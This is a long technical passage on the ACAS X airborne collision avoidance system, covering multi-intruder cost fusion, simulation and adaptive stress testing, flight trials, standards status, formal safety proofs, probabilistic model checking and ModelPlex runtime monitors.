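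*Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aircraft Using Coordination Tables*, by Tompa, Wulfe and colleagues (2016), gives the principle behind this approach: each aircraft should turn in the direction it would take in an optimal joint solution. The two aircraft need to agree only on directions, so they can use different collision avoidance systems.

Advisories can still conflict when aircraft agree on turns. Londner (2015) describes an unmanned aircraft climbing slowly near its maximum altitude while a TCAS-equipped aircraft descends towards it. TCAS advises its crew to keep descending and pass below. At about the same time, the unmanned aircraft's system advises a turn. The unmanned aircraft cannot turn so close to its maximum altitude without losing height, so it descends too, and the TCAS advisory no longer resolves the conflict. The horizontal tables of ACAS Xu cannot account for this descent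 because they treat vertical motion as independent of turns.

### Combining the costs of several intruders

Encounters with several intruders are rare. Asmar cites an earlier search that found 3,803 of them in nine months of data, 95% of which involved three aircraft. Adding even one more intruder to the grid would make the table far too large, so ACAS X has to work from the single-intruder costs.

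TCAS chooses an advisory for each intruder separately and then reconciles the advisories. If they all have the same direction, it issues the strongest. If not, further rules either select one direction or limit the vertical rate in both. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer also built on single-intruder solutions in *Decomposition methods for optimized collision avoidance with multiple threats* (2011). ACAS X uses cost fusion, a method from this line of work that combines the costs for each intruder instead of the advisories.

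For each intruder, the system calculates the cost of every action as if that intruder were alone, including online costs. It can then either add the costs across intruders or keep only the highest. In both cases it selects the action with the lowest result. Asmar and Kochenderfer illustrate the difference with invented costs:

| | No advisory | Climb | Descend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder 1 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
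| Intruder 2 | 15 | 0 | 8 |
| Sum | 28 | 11 | 15 |
| Highest | 15 | 11 | 8 |

Adding the two intruders' costs for each manoeuvre favours the climb, which removes the danger from intruder 2 but leaves a cost of 11 for intruder 1. Using only the higher of the two costs favours the descent, because neither intruder then has a cost above 8.

The costs include penalties for alerts and reversals as well as the risk of an NMAC. Adding the costs counts these penalties once for each intruder, although the pilot receives only one advisory. Addition would make more sense if the costs represented only the risk of an NMAC. With the figures as percentages, the climb would then lead to an average of 11 NMACs per 100 encounters and the descent to 15.

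Suppose a climb would reduce the probability of an NMAC with one intruder from 1% to 0.6% and leave the probability for a second intruder at 0.2%. The reduction of 0.004 exceeds the alert cost of 0.0025, so the system should alert. If it added the costs for the two intruders, it would count the alert cost twice, for a total of 0.005, and wait. ACAS X instead uses the highest cost from any intruder for each action, which is 0.010 for waiting and 0.0085 for climbing, so it alerts.

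### Late alerts and harmless aircraft

Neither method can make the system alert earlier than it would for one of the intruders alone. If "clear of conflict" has the lowest cost for each intruder, it also has the lowest sum and the lowest maximum. The maximum is lowest because every other action has at least as high a cost for the most dangerous intruder. Yet an aircraft that has to pass above two intruders may need to climb farther than it would for one, and each extra 200 ft takes eight seconds at 1,500 ft/min.

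A distant aircraft can delay the alert even more. Suppose the nearer intruder has a cost of 0.020 for waiting and 0.012 for climbing. A harmless aircraft 1,100 ft above or below has a cost of about 0 for waiting but at least 0.0325 for climbing, because the alert adds 0.0025 and the 2013 model adds 0.03 for an intruder that far away. The higher cost for each action is then 0.020 for waiting and 0.0325 for climbing, so the system waits and issues no alert for the nearer intruder, which is a real threat.

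ACAS X therefore includes an intruder's costs only if that intruder alone would trigger an alert. With this filter, it alerts at the same time as in a single-intruder encounter, and the two ways of combining costs lead to very similar policies. The drawback is that an aircraft flying level 600 ft above may not influence the decision to climb away from another one below until the upper aircraft is itself a threat.

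An advisory against one intruder also affects the costs for the others, because the table's advisory state records only that the pilot has an advisory, not which aircraft caused it. The table therefore leaves out the usual alert cost for a new advisory against a second intruder, and the system may issue that advisory too soon. To compensate, the designers lowered the cost of "clear of conflict" for the second intruder by 0.0025, the cost of an alert.

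### Flying between two intruders

When one intruder is above and another is below, the safest course may be to fly between them. None of the single-intruder advisories limits both climbing and descending, so ACAS X adds a multi-intruder level-off, which limits the vertical rate to 250 ft/min in either direction. The system considers this advisory when it would advise a climb to avoid one intruder and a descent to avoid another.

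The table contains no cost for a level-off, so the system derives one from other entries. For each intruder, it takes the cost of the best advisory in the preferred direction, and it combines these costs in the usual way. The result would equal the cost of another action, so the designers subtract 0.005 from it to make the system choose the level-off, and 0.001 to make the system continue one.

The system also sends a different message to each equipped intruder, telling the upper one not to descend and the lower one not to climb. Unequipped intruders will not make room like this. To avoid an NMAC with both, the own aircraft needs a gap of at least 200 ft between them, and in one of Asmar and Kochenderfer's examples the gap was only 170 ft. ACAS X therefore rules out a level-off within 150 ft vertically of an unequipped intruder. In simulations with two unequipped intruders, removing this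 rule raised the risk ratio from 0.041 to 0.072.

### Tests with three or more aircraft

Asmar and Kochenderfer compared the complete logic with TCAS in simulated three-aircraft encounters. The risk ratios in the first row are based only on NMACs that involve the equipped aircraft, so they can't be compared with those in the other rows.

| Equipped aircraft | ACAS X | TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 0.104 | 0.130 |
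| Two of three | 0.106 | 0.117 |
| All three | 0.072 | 0.084 |

ACAS X had a lower risk ratio in each case and alerted less often, but its advantage was much smaller than in encounters between two equipped aircraft. When all three aircraft were equipped, its risk ratio was more than 20 times the 0.0033 it achieved in encounters between two.

When two of the three aircraft were equipped, ACAS X induced 311 NMACs per million encounters, compared with 217 for TCAS. In many of these cases, an advisory to avoid one equipped aircraft sent the other towards the unequipped one. Often the advisory was a level-off that would have worked if the third aircraft had also been equipped and had moved out of the way.

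Asmar also simulated groups of up to ten aircraft converging on the same point, all with ACAS X or all with TCAS. With more than three aircraft, ACAS X had a much lower risk ratio than TCAS. TCAS tends to treat several intruders as one large obstacle and go around it, which works well for two intruders but less well as the number grows.

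## Simulation, stress testing and flight trials

The tracker, the logic table and the online costs affect one another, so engineers test them as a single system. In the simulator, two aircraft approach each other and the collision avoidance software runs once a second, as in flight. The software receives simulated sensor readings and selects an advisory. A model of the pilot turns the advisory into a manoeuvre, and the aircraft's new positions produce the next readings. A badly chosen online cost can cause a near mid-air collision (NMAC) in the simulator even if every entry in the table is correct.

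Engineers also simulate each encounter without the system to count the NMACs the system prevented and those it induced. For the ninth version of the tuned logic, Holland and colleagues found that induced NMACs contributed 0.008 to the risk ratio, compared with 0.016 for TCAS. But in Asmar's simulations of two equipped aircraft, ACAS X induced more NMACs than TCAS, so the choice of encounters can change which system looks better.

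### Encounter models

Encounter models are meant to produce close encounters in roughly the proportions found in real traffic. Researchers built the US model used for the radar-based tests of 2011 by searching radar tracks for aircraft that came close together, extracting variables such as altitude and speed, and fitting a probability distribution to them.

Katz and colleagues explain that the distribution must capture how the variables are related. High-flying aircraft tend to be fast, so a model that drew altitude and speed separately would produce too many slow aircraft at 36,000 ft. Researchers usually represent these relationships with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which an arrow from altitude to speed means the probabilities for speed depend on altitude. The simulator samples the starting situation from one network. A second, dynamic network gives the probabilities of the next values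 given the present ones, and the simulator applies it step by step to produce the flight paths.

If both aircraft are in contact with air traffic control, a controller may already have turned one of them away from the other. A correlated encounter model accounts for this by generating the two paths together. An uncorrelated model, used for aircraft flying by sight with no controller coordinating them, generates each path separately and then combines them into an encounter. Researchers have built uncorrelated models for gliders, balloons, small drones and air ambulance helicopters, among others. There may be too little data on new types of aircraft, in which case the model is based on expert judgement.

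No single set of encounters can test everything, so Holland and colleagues used the US encounter model and a European one to measure safety, recorded traffic to measure alerts, and small specialised models to test procedures such as parallel approaches. They also examined hundreds of encounters individually. ACAS X was supposed to equal or beat TCAS on every measure, but its ninth version still strengthened its advisories slightly more often than TCAS did.

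### Counting rare events

If an NMAC has probability p and engineers run N independent simulations, they should expect about Np NMACs. The relative error of their estimate, meaning its standard error divided by the true value, is approximately

> relative error ≈ 1 / √(N × p)

Estimating the probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) with a relative error of 10% requires about 100 simulated NMACs. If the probability is one in a million per simulation, that takes about 100 million simulations. Van Beek used the same rule of thumb, 100 occurrences of the rare event, to justify 10,000 runs for each uncertain case. But 10,000 runs produce about 100 NMACs only if the probability is 1%. At 0.1%, they produce about ten, and the relative error is over 30%.

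Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by simulating dangerous encounters more often than they occur and then giving each one less weight. Suppose NMACs happen only when the intruder suddenly climbs, one encounter in 10,000 includes such a climb, and 1% of those end in an NMAC. The overall probability is then one in a million. If engineers put a sudden climb into half of their simulations, these encounters appear at 5,000 times their real rate, so each gets a weight of 1/5,000. In 20,000 simulations, 10,000 include the climb and about 100 end in an NMAC. The estimate is 100 × 1/5,000 ÷ 20,000, or one in a million, with the same 10% relative error as 100 million plain simulations.

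The method works badly if the engineers are wrong about which encounters are dangerous. Suppose encounters without a sudden climb also have a one-in-a-million chance of an NMAC, which doubles the true probability. The 10,000 simulations without a climb will almost certainly contain no NMAC, so the estimate will be half the true value and will look precise. Katz and colleagues describe a partial remedy, the cross-entropy method, which adjusts which encounters are simulated over several rounds.

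Even with millions of encounters, the results depend on the data set. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, reproduce a comparison by Lincoln Laboratory of TCAS with a late development version of ACAS Xa:

| Measure | Encounters | TCAS | ACAS Xa | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMAC probability, US encounter model | 5,956,128 | 0.0218% | 0.0174% | 20% |
| NMAC probability, second data set | 75,173,906 | 0.0436% | 0.0363% | 17% |
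| NMAC probability, third data set | 100,000 | 4.11% | 1.87% | 54% |
| Aircraft receiving alerts, recorded traffic | 293,101 | 252,656 | 121,267 | 52% |
| Reversals, recorded traffic | 293,101 | 1,029 | 556 | 46% |

If every encounter had equal weight, the first row would correspond to roughly 1,300 NMACs for TCAS and 1,040 for ACAS Xa, a difference far too large to be chance. But in 2013 Holland and colleagues reported a 59% reduction in risk, also using the US encounter model. The later version had a much smaller advantage, though the two tests may have differed in pilots, sensors or mix of equipped aircraft.

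### Steering the simulation towards a failure

An estimate of how often NMACs occur does not tell engineers what causes them. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely path to an NMAC from a given starting situation. Lee and colleagues treat this search as another MDP, in which the actions are the random disturbances and the aim is to make the collision avoidance system fail. They use rewards, but the same problem in terms of costs is to minimise

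> cost of a path = sum over t of [ −log p(xₜ | sₜ) ] + final cost

Here xₜ is the disturbance at second t, and p(xₜ | sₜ) is its likelihood in state sₜ under the encounter model. If there is no NMAC, the final penalty is the minimum distance between the aircraft, which steers the search toward closer encounters. If there is an NMAC, a fixed bonus replaces this penalty and is large enough that the search prioritizes finding an NMAC over making it likely.

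The logarithms turn a product of probabilities into a sum. Two unusual turns with a probability of 0.1 each receive a total penalty of 2.3 + 2.3 = 4.6, while a single manoeuvre with a probability of 0.02 receives a penalty of 3.9. If both lead to an NMAC, the search ranks the single manoeuvre higher, because its probability of 0.02 is greater than 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

The researchers had ACAS X only as a compiled program, which did not let them read or set its internal state. They controlled it through random seeds, the numbers that determine a simulator's random choices. Their algorithm, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, works as follows:

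1. The simulator starts from a fixed situation, and the algorithm picks a seed for each simulated second.
2. In the part of the encounter it has already explored, the algorithm favours seeds that led to low costs, with a bonus for seeds it has rarely tried. From time to time it adds a new seed.
3. Beyond that part, it picks seeds at random until the encounter ends.
4. It calculates the cost of the whole path and updates its estimates for the seeds it used.
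5. After 2,000 repetitions, in the two-aircraft tests, it returns the path with the lowest cost.

Replaying the same seeds reproduces the encounter exactly, so developers can study each failure second by second.

### Failures in the ACAS X prototypes

Lee and colleagues applied the method to development versions of ACAS Xa, with every aircraft equipped. In the last two searches, they ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and looked for encounters in which only one of them failed.

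| Search | Starting situations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, two aircraft | 100 | NMAC found from 18 |
| ACAS X, three aircraft | 100 | NMAC found from 25 |
| NMAC with ACAS X but not with TCAS | 2,700 | 28 paths, from 10 situations |
| NMAC with TCAS but not with ACAS X | 2,700 | 39 paths, from 22 situations |

The algorithm chose the disturbances to cause failures, so the 18% and 25% are not failure rates. An unsuccessful search also does not prove that a situation is safe. But the method is much more efficient than random simulation, which found no NMACs in the two-aircraft encounters when given the same computing time on a laptop.

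In several of the two-aircraft failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude while one pilot was still reacting to the first advisory, and that pilot then climbed towards the other aircraft from below. Other failures involved a sharp turn, a sudden vertical manoeuvre just before the aircraft passed each other, or a pilot who moved against the advisory before complying. Most had more than one cause. ACAS X still resolved most cases in which the pilot initially moved the wrong way, which is somewhat reassuring after the Überlingen collision.

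The most useful result came from encounters in which three aircraft converged on one point. Coordination messages pass between pairs of aircraft. If an aircraft receives conflicting messages from the other two, it levels off so that they can pass above and below it. In some of these encounters, all three aircraft received conflicting messages, so all three systems gave the same level-off advisory and the aircraft flew towards each other without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X team already knew of the problem and was working on a solution, as was the TCAS team.

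The side-by-side searches showed a drawback of alerting late. ACAS X avoids many needless alarms by waiting, but if an aircraft is climbing or descending very fast, the pilot may have too little time to level off. TCAS resolved some of these encounters because it alerted earlier. Lee and colleagues considered all 28 ACAS X failures rare in practice.

The searches varied only how the pilots flew. The sensors had no errors, and pilots complied after exactly five seconds, or three for a later advisory. The searches therefore could not find failures caused by a faulty altimeter or a pilot who never responds.

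### Flight trials

Flight tests cannot measure the risk of a near mid-air collision, because too few are flown and the aircraft have to stay safely apart. The ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters in two major tests during development. Even if these had been a random sample, 279 encounters without a failure would show only that the failure probability was probably below about 1%. Katz and colleagues describe the purpose of the tests as improving the system and checking the simulator. The flights provided data to correct the simulation models, revealed several performance problems and let pilots comment on the alerts.

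In the operational evaluation that followed, ACAS Xa flew across the United States for nine months in unscripted traffic. The evaluation led to changes in the traffic advisory logic and further adjustments to the trackers. Tracker problems are likely to appear in flight because a simulated sensor makes only the errors that engineers have programmed.

The equivalent programme for TCAS also found surveillance problems and led engineers to raise the low-altitude limit on advisories. That limit was in effect in the Washington collision.

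### Learning from advisories in service

Once a system is in service, collisions are too rare to show whether it is working. Katz and colleagues put the collision rate for jet transports at about one per 650 million flight hours and total traffic at more than 75 million hours a year, which works out to one collision every eight or nine years. Measuring the rate to within 10% would take 100 collisions, or nearly 900 years of data.

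Regulators and researchers monitor advisories. Each time TCAS or ACAS X issues a resolution advisory, it broadcasts the advisory and information about the intruder. Analysts combine these messages with radar tracks of the surrounding traffic and look for patterns. If they find a problem, they can propose a change to the logic, pilot training or air traffic procedures.

The recorded encounters used to tune ACAS X came from the FAA's monitoring programme. According to Holland and colleagues, over 80% of the TCAS alerts occurred during normal operations, and about half involved aircraft deliberately passing 500 ft apart vertically. The ACAS X team prioritised these encounters in tuning, and the ninth version alerted 67% less often in them than TCAS did.

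Changing the logic after such a discovery is slow. Version 7.1 of TCAS took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it contained only a few changes. A new ACAS X table also has to go through testing, standardisation and certification before airlines can use it.

The broadcasts also record only what the system did, so there is no message when it fails to issue an advisory it should have issued. Analysts have to find such cases by searching radar data for aircraft that passed too close to each other.

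### Standards, approvals and use in 2026

RTCA and EUROCAE jointly write the technical standards. The standard for ACAS X includes the logic as computer code. The FAA then issues an order that sets requirements for the equipment, and manufacturers must also get approval to install it on each type of aircraft.

| Variant | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xa | DO-385A | Accepted in the United States and Europe |
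| ACAS Xo | Published with Xa | Covered by the same FAA order as Xa; not assessed for Europe as of 2024 |
| ACAS Xu | DO-386 / ED-275 | Standard published; outside the European rule for large aeroplanes |
| ACAS sXu | DO-396 | Standard published; outside the European rule for large aeroplanes |
| ACAS Xr | Draft | Open for comment in March 2026 |

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) requires turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kg or can carry more than 19 passengers to have either TCAS version 7.1 or ACAS Xa. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which had recommended this rule, treats ACAS Xa as validated for European airspace in *Opinion No 03/2024* (2024) but leaves its use voluntary. In a draft of the regulation, EASA describes Xa as the only ACAS X variant shown to be equivalent to TCAS there.

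Any airline use of ACAS Xa is probably very recent and limited. The International Federation of Airworthiness wrote in 2026 that ACAS Xa was already replacing TCAS on commercial aircraft as airlines renewed their avionics, but the NTSB found that no airline was using it in January. The NTSB's finding carries more weight because it is more specific and came from a detailed investigation. There appear to be no published figures on how ACAS Xa performs in airline service.

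A requirement to carry ACAS Xa could speed up its adoption in the United States. The House Armed Services Committee's *alert act section by section* describes a bill that would have the FAA set up a committee to recommend how to require ACAS Xa on aircraft that must now carry TCAS. The FAA committee would also have to consider expected changes to the ACAS Xa standard, so the version airlines eventually install may differ from the one tested so far.

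### Evaluations from outside the development team

The developers also produced much of the test evidence. Lincoln Laboratory built the main US encounter model and made the comparison with TCAS above, and the stress-testing researchers belonged to the ACAS X validation team. Their results are more credible because they were willing to publish failures, but they did not choose their questions independently of the programme.

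Two Dutch evaluations used CAVEAT, a simulator that the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre developed with EUROCONTROL and the company Everis. In one, by van Beek, ACAS Xa generally had fewer NMACs than TCAS. The angle between the aircraft's courses strongly affected the NMAC probability for TCAS but had little or no effect for ACAS Xa. Van Beek constructed her encounters by varying one feature at a time, so her results show where each system is weak but not how often aircraft would meet those conditions.

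Stroeve and Kroon were more critical of ACAS Xu. This variant gives remote pilots last-minute advisories as well as earlier guidance on staying "well clear" of other traffic, which means keeping a much larger distance than the one that defines an NMAC. They simulated eight encounters between unmanned aircraft on collision courses, with various delays and sensor errors. The aircraft failed to stay well clear in 24.65% of the 8,000 runs, and 0.15% of the runs ended in an NMAC. The aircraft failed to stay well clear in about 51% of runs when only one of them had the system, its pilot was slow and the sensors had errors.

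In some runs the aircraft also became stuck in what the researchers call livelock. The guidance turned an aircraft away from the intruder and later allowed it to turn back, which recreated the conflict. This cycle repeated until the simulation ended with the aircraft far from its destination. The manoeuvres added an average of 8.5 km of flight per encounter.

These figures are not estimates for ordinary traffic, because the simulated pilots followed the guidance exactly and returned to their course as soon as it allowed. Earlier trials with human pilots had not produced livelock. Stroeve and Kroon were also comparing ACAS Xu with their own method, which had access to the aircraft's planned routes. Livelock is still a weakness of the guidance, and a test that counts only NMACs would miss it, because aircraft that keep pushing each other off course may never come close enough for one.

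## Proving where the advice is safe

Even 75 million simulated encounters are only a sample, because positions and speeds vary continuously. A mathematical proof can cover every encounter of a given kind, but the ACAS X logic table is too large to verify directly. It has 29,212,664 interpolation regions, which are the boxes between neighbouring grid points. Each box has its own formula for the cost of every action, and two aircraft may cross many boxes in one encounter while the advice changes from second to second. No table could prevent every NMAC, since some aircraft start too close together for any advisory to help.

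Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, found a way round the problem:

1. They described the aircraft with equations of continuous motion, independently of the MDP behind the table.
2. For each advisory they worked out a safe region, a set of positions and speeds from which following the advisory prevents every NMAC. They proved this with KeYmaera, a program for checking proofs about hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with separate decisions.
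3. They looked up the table's advice at each grid point and checked whether the point lay in the safe region for that advice.

The proof does not depend on the table, so it remains valid when the developers compute a new one.

### Where the parabola and the straight line come from

In the simplest case, two aircraft approach head-on at a constant closing speed, and the system tells the own aircraft to climb at a rate of at least V. The pilot reacts at once, with an upward acceleration of at least a. If the pilot does the bare minimum, the vertical rate takes (V − v)/a seconds to rise from its initial value v to V. The height gained after t seconds of this phase is

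> v × t + a × t² / 2

This part of the path is a parabola. The vertical rate then stays at V, so the rest is a straight line:

> V × t − (V − v)² / (2a)

The subtracted term is the height lost by not climbing at V from the start.

A pilot who does more than the minimum will always be higher than the minimum path. An intruder is therefore safe if it stays more than 100 ft below that path whenever the aircraft are within 500 ft of each other horizontally. Positions above the path do not count as safe, because the advisory sets no upper limit on the climb.

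Suppose both aircraft are level, 8,000 ft apart and closing at 500 ft/s. The advisory is to climb at 1,500 ft/min, or 25 ft/s, and the own aircraft accelerates to that rate at 8 ft/s², about a quarter of g. The aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally after 7,500 / 500 = 15 seconds. By then the own aircraft has climbed at least 25 × 15 − 25² / 16 = 336 ft. The advisory is safe if the intruder started less than 236 ft above, since the own aircraft is then more than 100 ft higher than the intruder. A starting height of 200 ft is therefore inside the safe region, and 300 ft is outside it.

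The result changes considerably if the pilot is slow to respond. In one version of the proof, the pilot may do anything for the first three seconds, including accelerating downwards at a third of g. In the example, the aircraft would then lose 48 ft of height and be descending at 32 ft/s. The intruder would have to start at least 51 ft below the own aircraft for the advice to be provably safe.

Other straight-line encounters reduce to the head-on case. If the aircraft will pass n feet to one side of each other, the intruder crosses a narrower part of the 500 ft circle, and √(500² − n²) replaces 500 in the calculation. For n = 300, this is 400 ft. If n is more than 500, there can be no NMAC.

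### Comparing the regions with the table

The researchers call a state a counterexample if the table's advice there is not provably safe but some other available advisory is. Their first comparison covered 4,461,600 head-on states in version 12 of the table. Of these, 44,306, or about 1%, were outside the safe region for the table's advice. No advisory was provably safe in 11,524 of those 44,306 states, and the other 32,782 were counterexamples.

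In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues extended the comparison to all 648,591,384,375 combinations of grid values in version 13. With a three-second pilot delay, they found 15.2 billion counterexamples, or 2.3% of the total. The remaining 97.7% includes states in which no advisory was provably safe, so not all of it was proved safe.

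*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) gives a clearer breakdown, covering about 196 billion states in which no advisory was yet in force. Depending on the assumed delay and acceleration, 14.8 to 15.5 billion of these were counterexamples and 10.4 to 13.5 billion had no provably safe advisory. The table's advice was provably safe in the remaining states, which number roughly 170 billion, or about 86%. This is a share of the grid, not of real encounters, and the grid includes many combinations that aircraft rarely reach.

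The comparison also proves nothing about states between grid points. Suppose the costs of climbing, staying level and descending are 0, 0.4 and 1 at one grid point, and 1, 0.4 and 0 at the next. Halfway between them, the interpolated costs are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. The system would select level flight there, although it is not the best action at either grid point. Jeannin and colleagues therefore describe the comparison as a thorough test of the table, not a verification.

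### An advisory that creates a conflict

In one counterexample from the 2015 comparison, the own aircraft is climbing at 3,000 ft/min. The intruder is 4,000 ft ahead and 1,200 ft above, descending at 3,000 ft/min, and the closing speed is 180 ft/s. If both aircraft continue unchanged, they cross in altitude before they are close horizontally. When they come within 500 ft horizontally, after about 19 seconds, the own aircraft is 744 ft above the intruder.

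The table's advice is "do not climb". A pilot who obeys at once levels off after gaining another 156 ft, and the intruder descends towards the same altitude. After 19 seconds the aircraft are 72 ft apart vertically, which is an NMAC. Continuing to climb at even 1,500 ft/min would have put the pilot's aircraft 258 ft above the intruder.

This was a real flaw, since following the advice was worse than ignoring it. Jeannin and colleagues traced it mainly to inaccurate estimates of the time until the aircraft would lose horizontal separation, and the developers began improving that part of the system. The developers had also found a similar "do not climb" case in their own simulations and were correcting it in a later version.

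Many other counterexamples came from the strict assumptions of the proof:

- The pilot follows the first advisory for ever, although ACAS X would often change it.
- The pilot may use the delay to manoeuvre in the worst possible direction, at up to half of g in some of the tests.
- An intruder that is climbing or descending fast never levels off, as real aircraft often do.

The safe regions are slightly smaller than they need to be, so a state outside them is not necessarily dangerous. The researchers had not sorted the billions of counterexamples into flaws and false alarms, so the totals are not a count of errors in ACAS X.

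### Safe for ever, or safe with a later advisory

The developers objected that the first test was too strict for a system that often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it only if necessary. When the team ran encounters based on the counterexamples through the full system, later advisories resolved many of those encounters.

In 2016 Jeannin and colleagues therefore introduced a weaker requirement. An advisory is "safeable" if it is safe for ever or if a later advisory can still make it safe. If the two level aircraft in the worked example were instead at the same altitude, the advisory "do not descend" would not be safe for ever, because the pilot could comply by staying level. But if the pilot started to climb at 1,500 ft/min five seconds later, the aircraft would gain 211 ft in the remaining ten seconds, which is enough to make the advisory safeable.

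When the advisory is to climb, the general proof uses the lowest and highest paths the pilot might take before the advice changes. It requires that either the strongest climb advisory would still work from the lowest path or the strongest descent advisory would still work from the highest.

This requirement reduced the number of counterexamples from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. The remaining ones deserve more attention because the proof does not show that a later advisory could keep the aircraft safe. In one of them, the own aircraft is descending at 2,000 ft/min and the intruder, 300 ft above, is descending at 3,000 ft/min. The table's advisory is to maintain the descent. Even the strongest descent advisory calls for only 2,500 ft/min, so the intruder keeps catching up, and by the time the pilot could respond to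 a reversal, it is too late to climb past the intruder. An initial advisory of "Do not descend" would have been safeable.

The researchers turned such cases into short test encounters for the developers. Some of the cases may still be false alarms, because the proof must fix one later advisory in advance, while ACAS X can choose it after observing the pilot's response.

### An intruder free to manoeuvre

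All these proofs assume that the intruder flies in a straight line at a constant vertical rate. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) instead treats the encounter as a game in which the intruder may make any permitted move. It proves that the own aircraft's pilot still has a winning strategy, meaning a way to choose accelerations that avoids an NMAC whichever permitted moves the intruder makes.

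If the intruder can accelerate vertically at up to c, the own aircraft must accelerate at a + c to be sure of gaining height at the same rate as before. If it can do so, the safe region stays the same; otherwise the region shrinks. In a separate version of the game, the intruder controls the closing speed up to a fixed maximum, and the advisory must be safe for every speed in that range.

Cleaveland and colleagues show the smaller regions in diagrams but do not measure the reduction. The worked example gives an idea of how large the reduction is. The table assumes the pilot reacts at once and the own aircraft's acceleration cannot exceed 8 ft/s².

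| What the intruder may do | Intruder is provably safe if it starts |
|---|---|
| Fly straight and level | less than 236 ft above |
| Accelerate vertically at up to 4 ft/s² | less than 197 ft above |
| Increase the closing speed to 1,000 ft/s | less than 48 ft above |

The strategy in the proof can require a high climb rate from the own aircraft, even though the restriction on vertical acceleration seems modest. The aircraft has to keep accelerating to match an intruder that may be doing the same. In the example, it could be climbing at 5,100 ft/min after 15 seconds, more than twice the rate of the strongest ACAS X advisory. The proof allows this because it limits the aircraft's acceleration but not its climb rate.

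The game also gives a weaker guarantee. In the earlier proofs, any pilot who complied with a safe advisory would avoid an NMAC, but the game guarantees only that a suitable response exists, and the pilot still has to choose it. The guarantee also requires the own aircraft to be more manoeuvrable than the intruder, and the intruder's limits to be known in advance. Cleaveland and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with the ACAS X table, so the number of counterexamples under these stricter conditions is unknown.

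### Calculating probabilities for every state

Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely an event is rather than proving that it cannot happen. It extends the 2011 report's state-by-state calculation of NMAC risk to any precisely defined event. In *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2014), von Essen and Giannakopoulou applied it to their reconstruction of the two-dimensional logic that Lincoln Laboratory published in 2011. Their model includes random pilot delays.

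From the worst starting state, the probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) was 0.069%. When the pilot always responded at once, the highest probability was 0.0000023%, about 30,000 times lower. Nearly all the remaining risk in this model therefore came from late responses. In the most likely paths to an NMAC when the pilot responded at once, the intruder changed its vertical rate twice at the wrong moments.

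The method also revealed that the system sometimes issued an advisory, withdrew it and issued another seconds later, a fault that an average NMAC rate would hide. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou suspected that the cost function was responsible, because it assigned a lower cost to withdrawing a climb advisory and then advising a descent than to a direct reversal. The 2013 design discourages this behaviour with an online cost for restarting an advisory.

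They then computed tables on finer grids and found, unexpectedly, that with unchanged costs the finer tables led to more NMACs. The extra precision had allowed dynamic programming to lower the total expected cost by issuing fewer alerts. Engineers who refine the grid therefore also need to retune the costs. The next table compares the original logic with a version that had twice the resolution and retuned costs.

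| How the researchers estimated the NMAC probability | Original grid | Finer grid, retuned costs |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking at twice the original resolution | 0.0485% | 0.0419% |
| Model checking at a much finer resolution | 0.0290% | 0.0231% |
| Simulation without a grid | about 0.026% | about 0.021% |

The finer grid reduced NMACs by every measure. But the coarser model check gave a risk for the original logic almost twice as high as simulation did, so a calculation that covers every state of a grid can still give the wrong probability for continuous flight.

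As ACAS X matured, Genin, Schmidt and colleagues developed a similar method, described in *Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system* (2016). It calculates the probability of each chosen event from every state of their model and finds the most likely sequences leading to that event.

### A proof has its own model gap

Model checking relies on many of the assumptions used to compute the table, such as an intruder that moves at random. The safe-region proofs avoid the grid and the random motion, but they assume perfect sensors, a single intruder, and a pilot who complies within a known time. The comparisons with the table leave out the online costs, so they do not cover the advice the complete system would give near the ground or to a second equipped aircraft.

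A safety proof that assumes pilots comply with advisories would not have applied at Überlingen, where neither crew responded as the TCAS logic assumed. An advisory can be provably safe in the model and still lead to a collision if the aircraft, sensors or pilots behave differently than the proof assumes.

The new gap is easier to examine because the proof's conditions are explicit limits on delay, acceleration and speed. Engineers can compare those limits with flight data, and a system can check some of them during flight. Jeannin and colleagues proposed using the safe regions to check the table's choice during flight and replace it with a provably safe advisory when necessary.

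## Runtime monitors and fallbacks

An online cost changes the ranking of the actions by a fixed rule, whether or not the model is still correct. For example, the penalty for an early reversal applies even if the pilot is flying the opposite way. A runtime monitor checks whether the flight still matches the designers' assumptions and, if it doesn't, passes the decision to a fallback, such as a simpler controller, a second table or the crew.

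### Checks derived from a proof

A safety proof applies only to aircraft that behave like the ones in the proof. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, illustrates the problem with a bouncing ball. An engineer who proves a model of the ball safe and then renames the file "car" has not made any car safer. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, describe a way to check during operation that the real system still behaves like the model:

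1. Engineers write a model of the controller and its physical surroundings, and prove that the model is safe.
2. A theorem prover turns the model into a formula that links the measurements before a step to those after it. If the formula is true, the model allows that step.
3. During operation, the system puts its measurements into the formula. This takes only simple arithmetic, because the prover did the hard part offline.
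4. If the formula is false, the system switches to a fail-safe action from the proved model.

Their example is a water tank that must not overflow. Suppose the tank can hold 10 litres and contains 9.5, and the controller sets the flow once a second. The model then allows an inflow of at most 0.5 litres per second. ModelPlex generates three monitors:

- The controller monitor checks each decision before it takes effect. It would block an inflow of 0.8.
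- The prediction monitor allows for a limited error in the model. If the real flow can differ from the chosen one by 0.1, it would block an inflow of 0.45, because the level could reach 10.05 litres.
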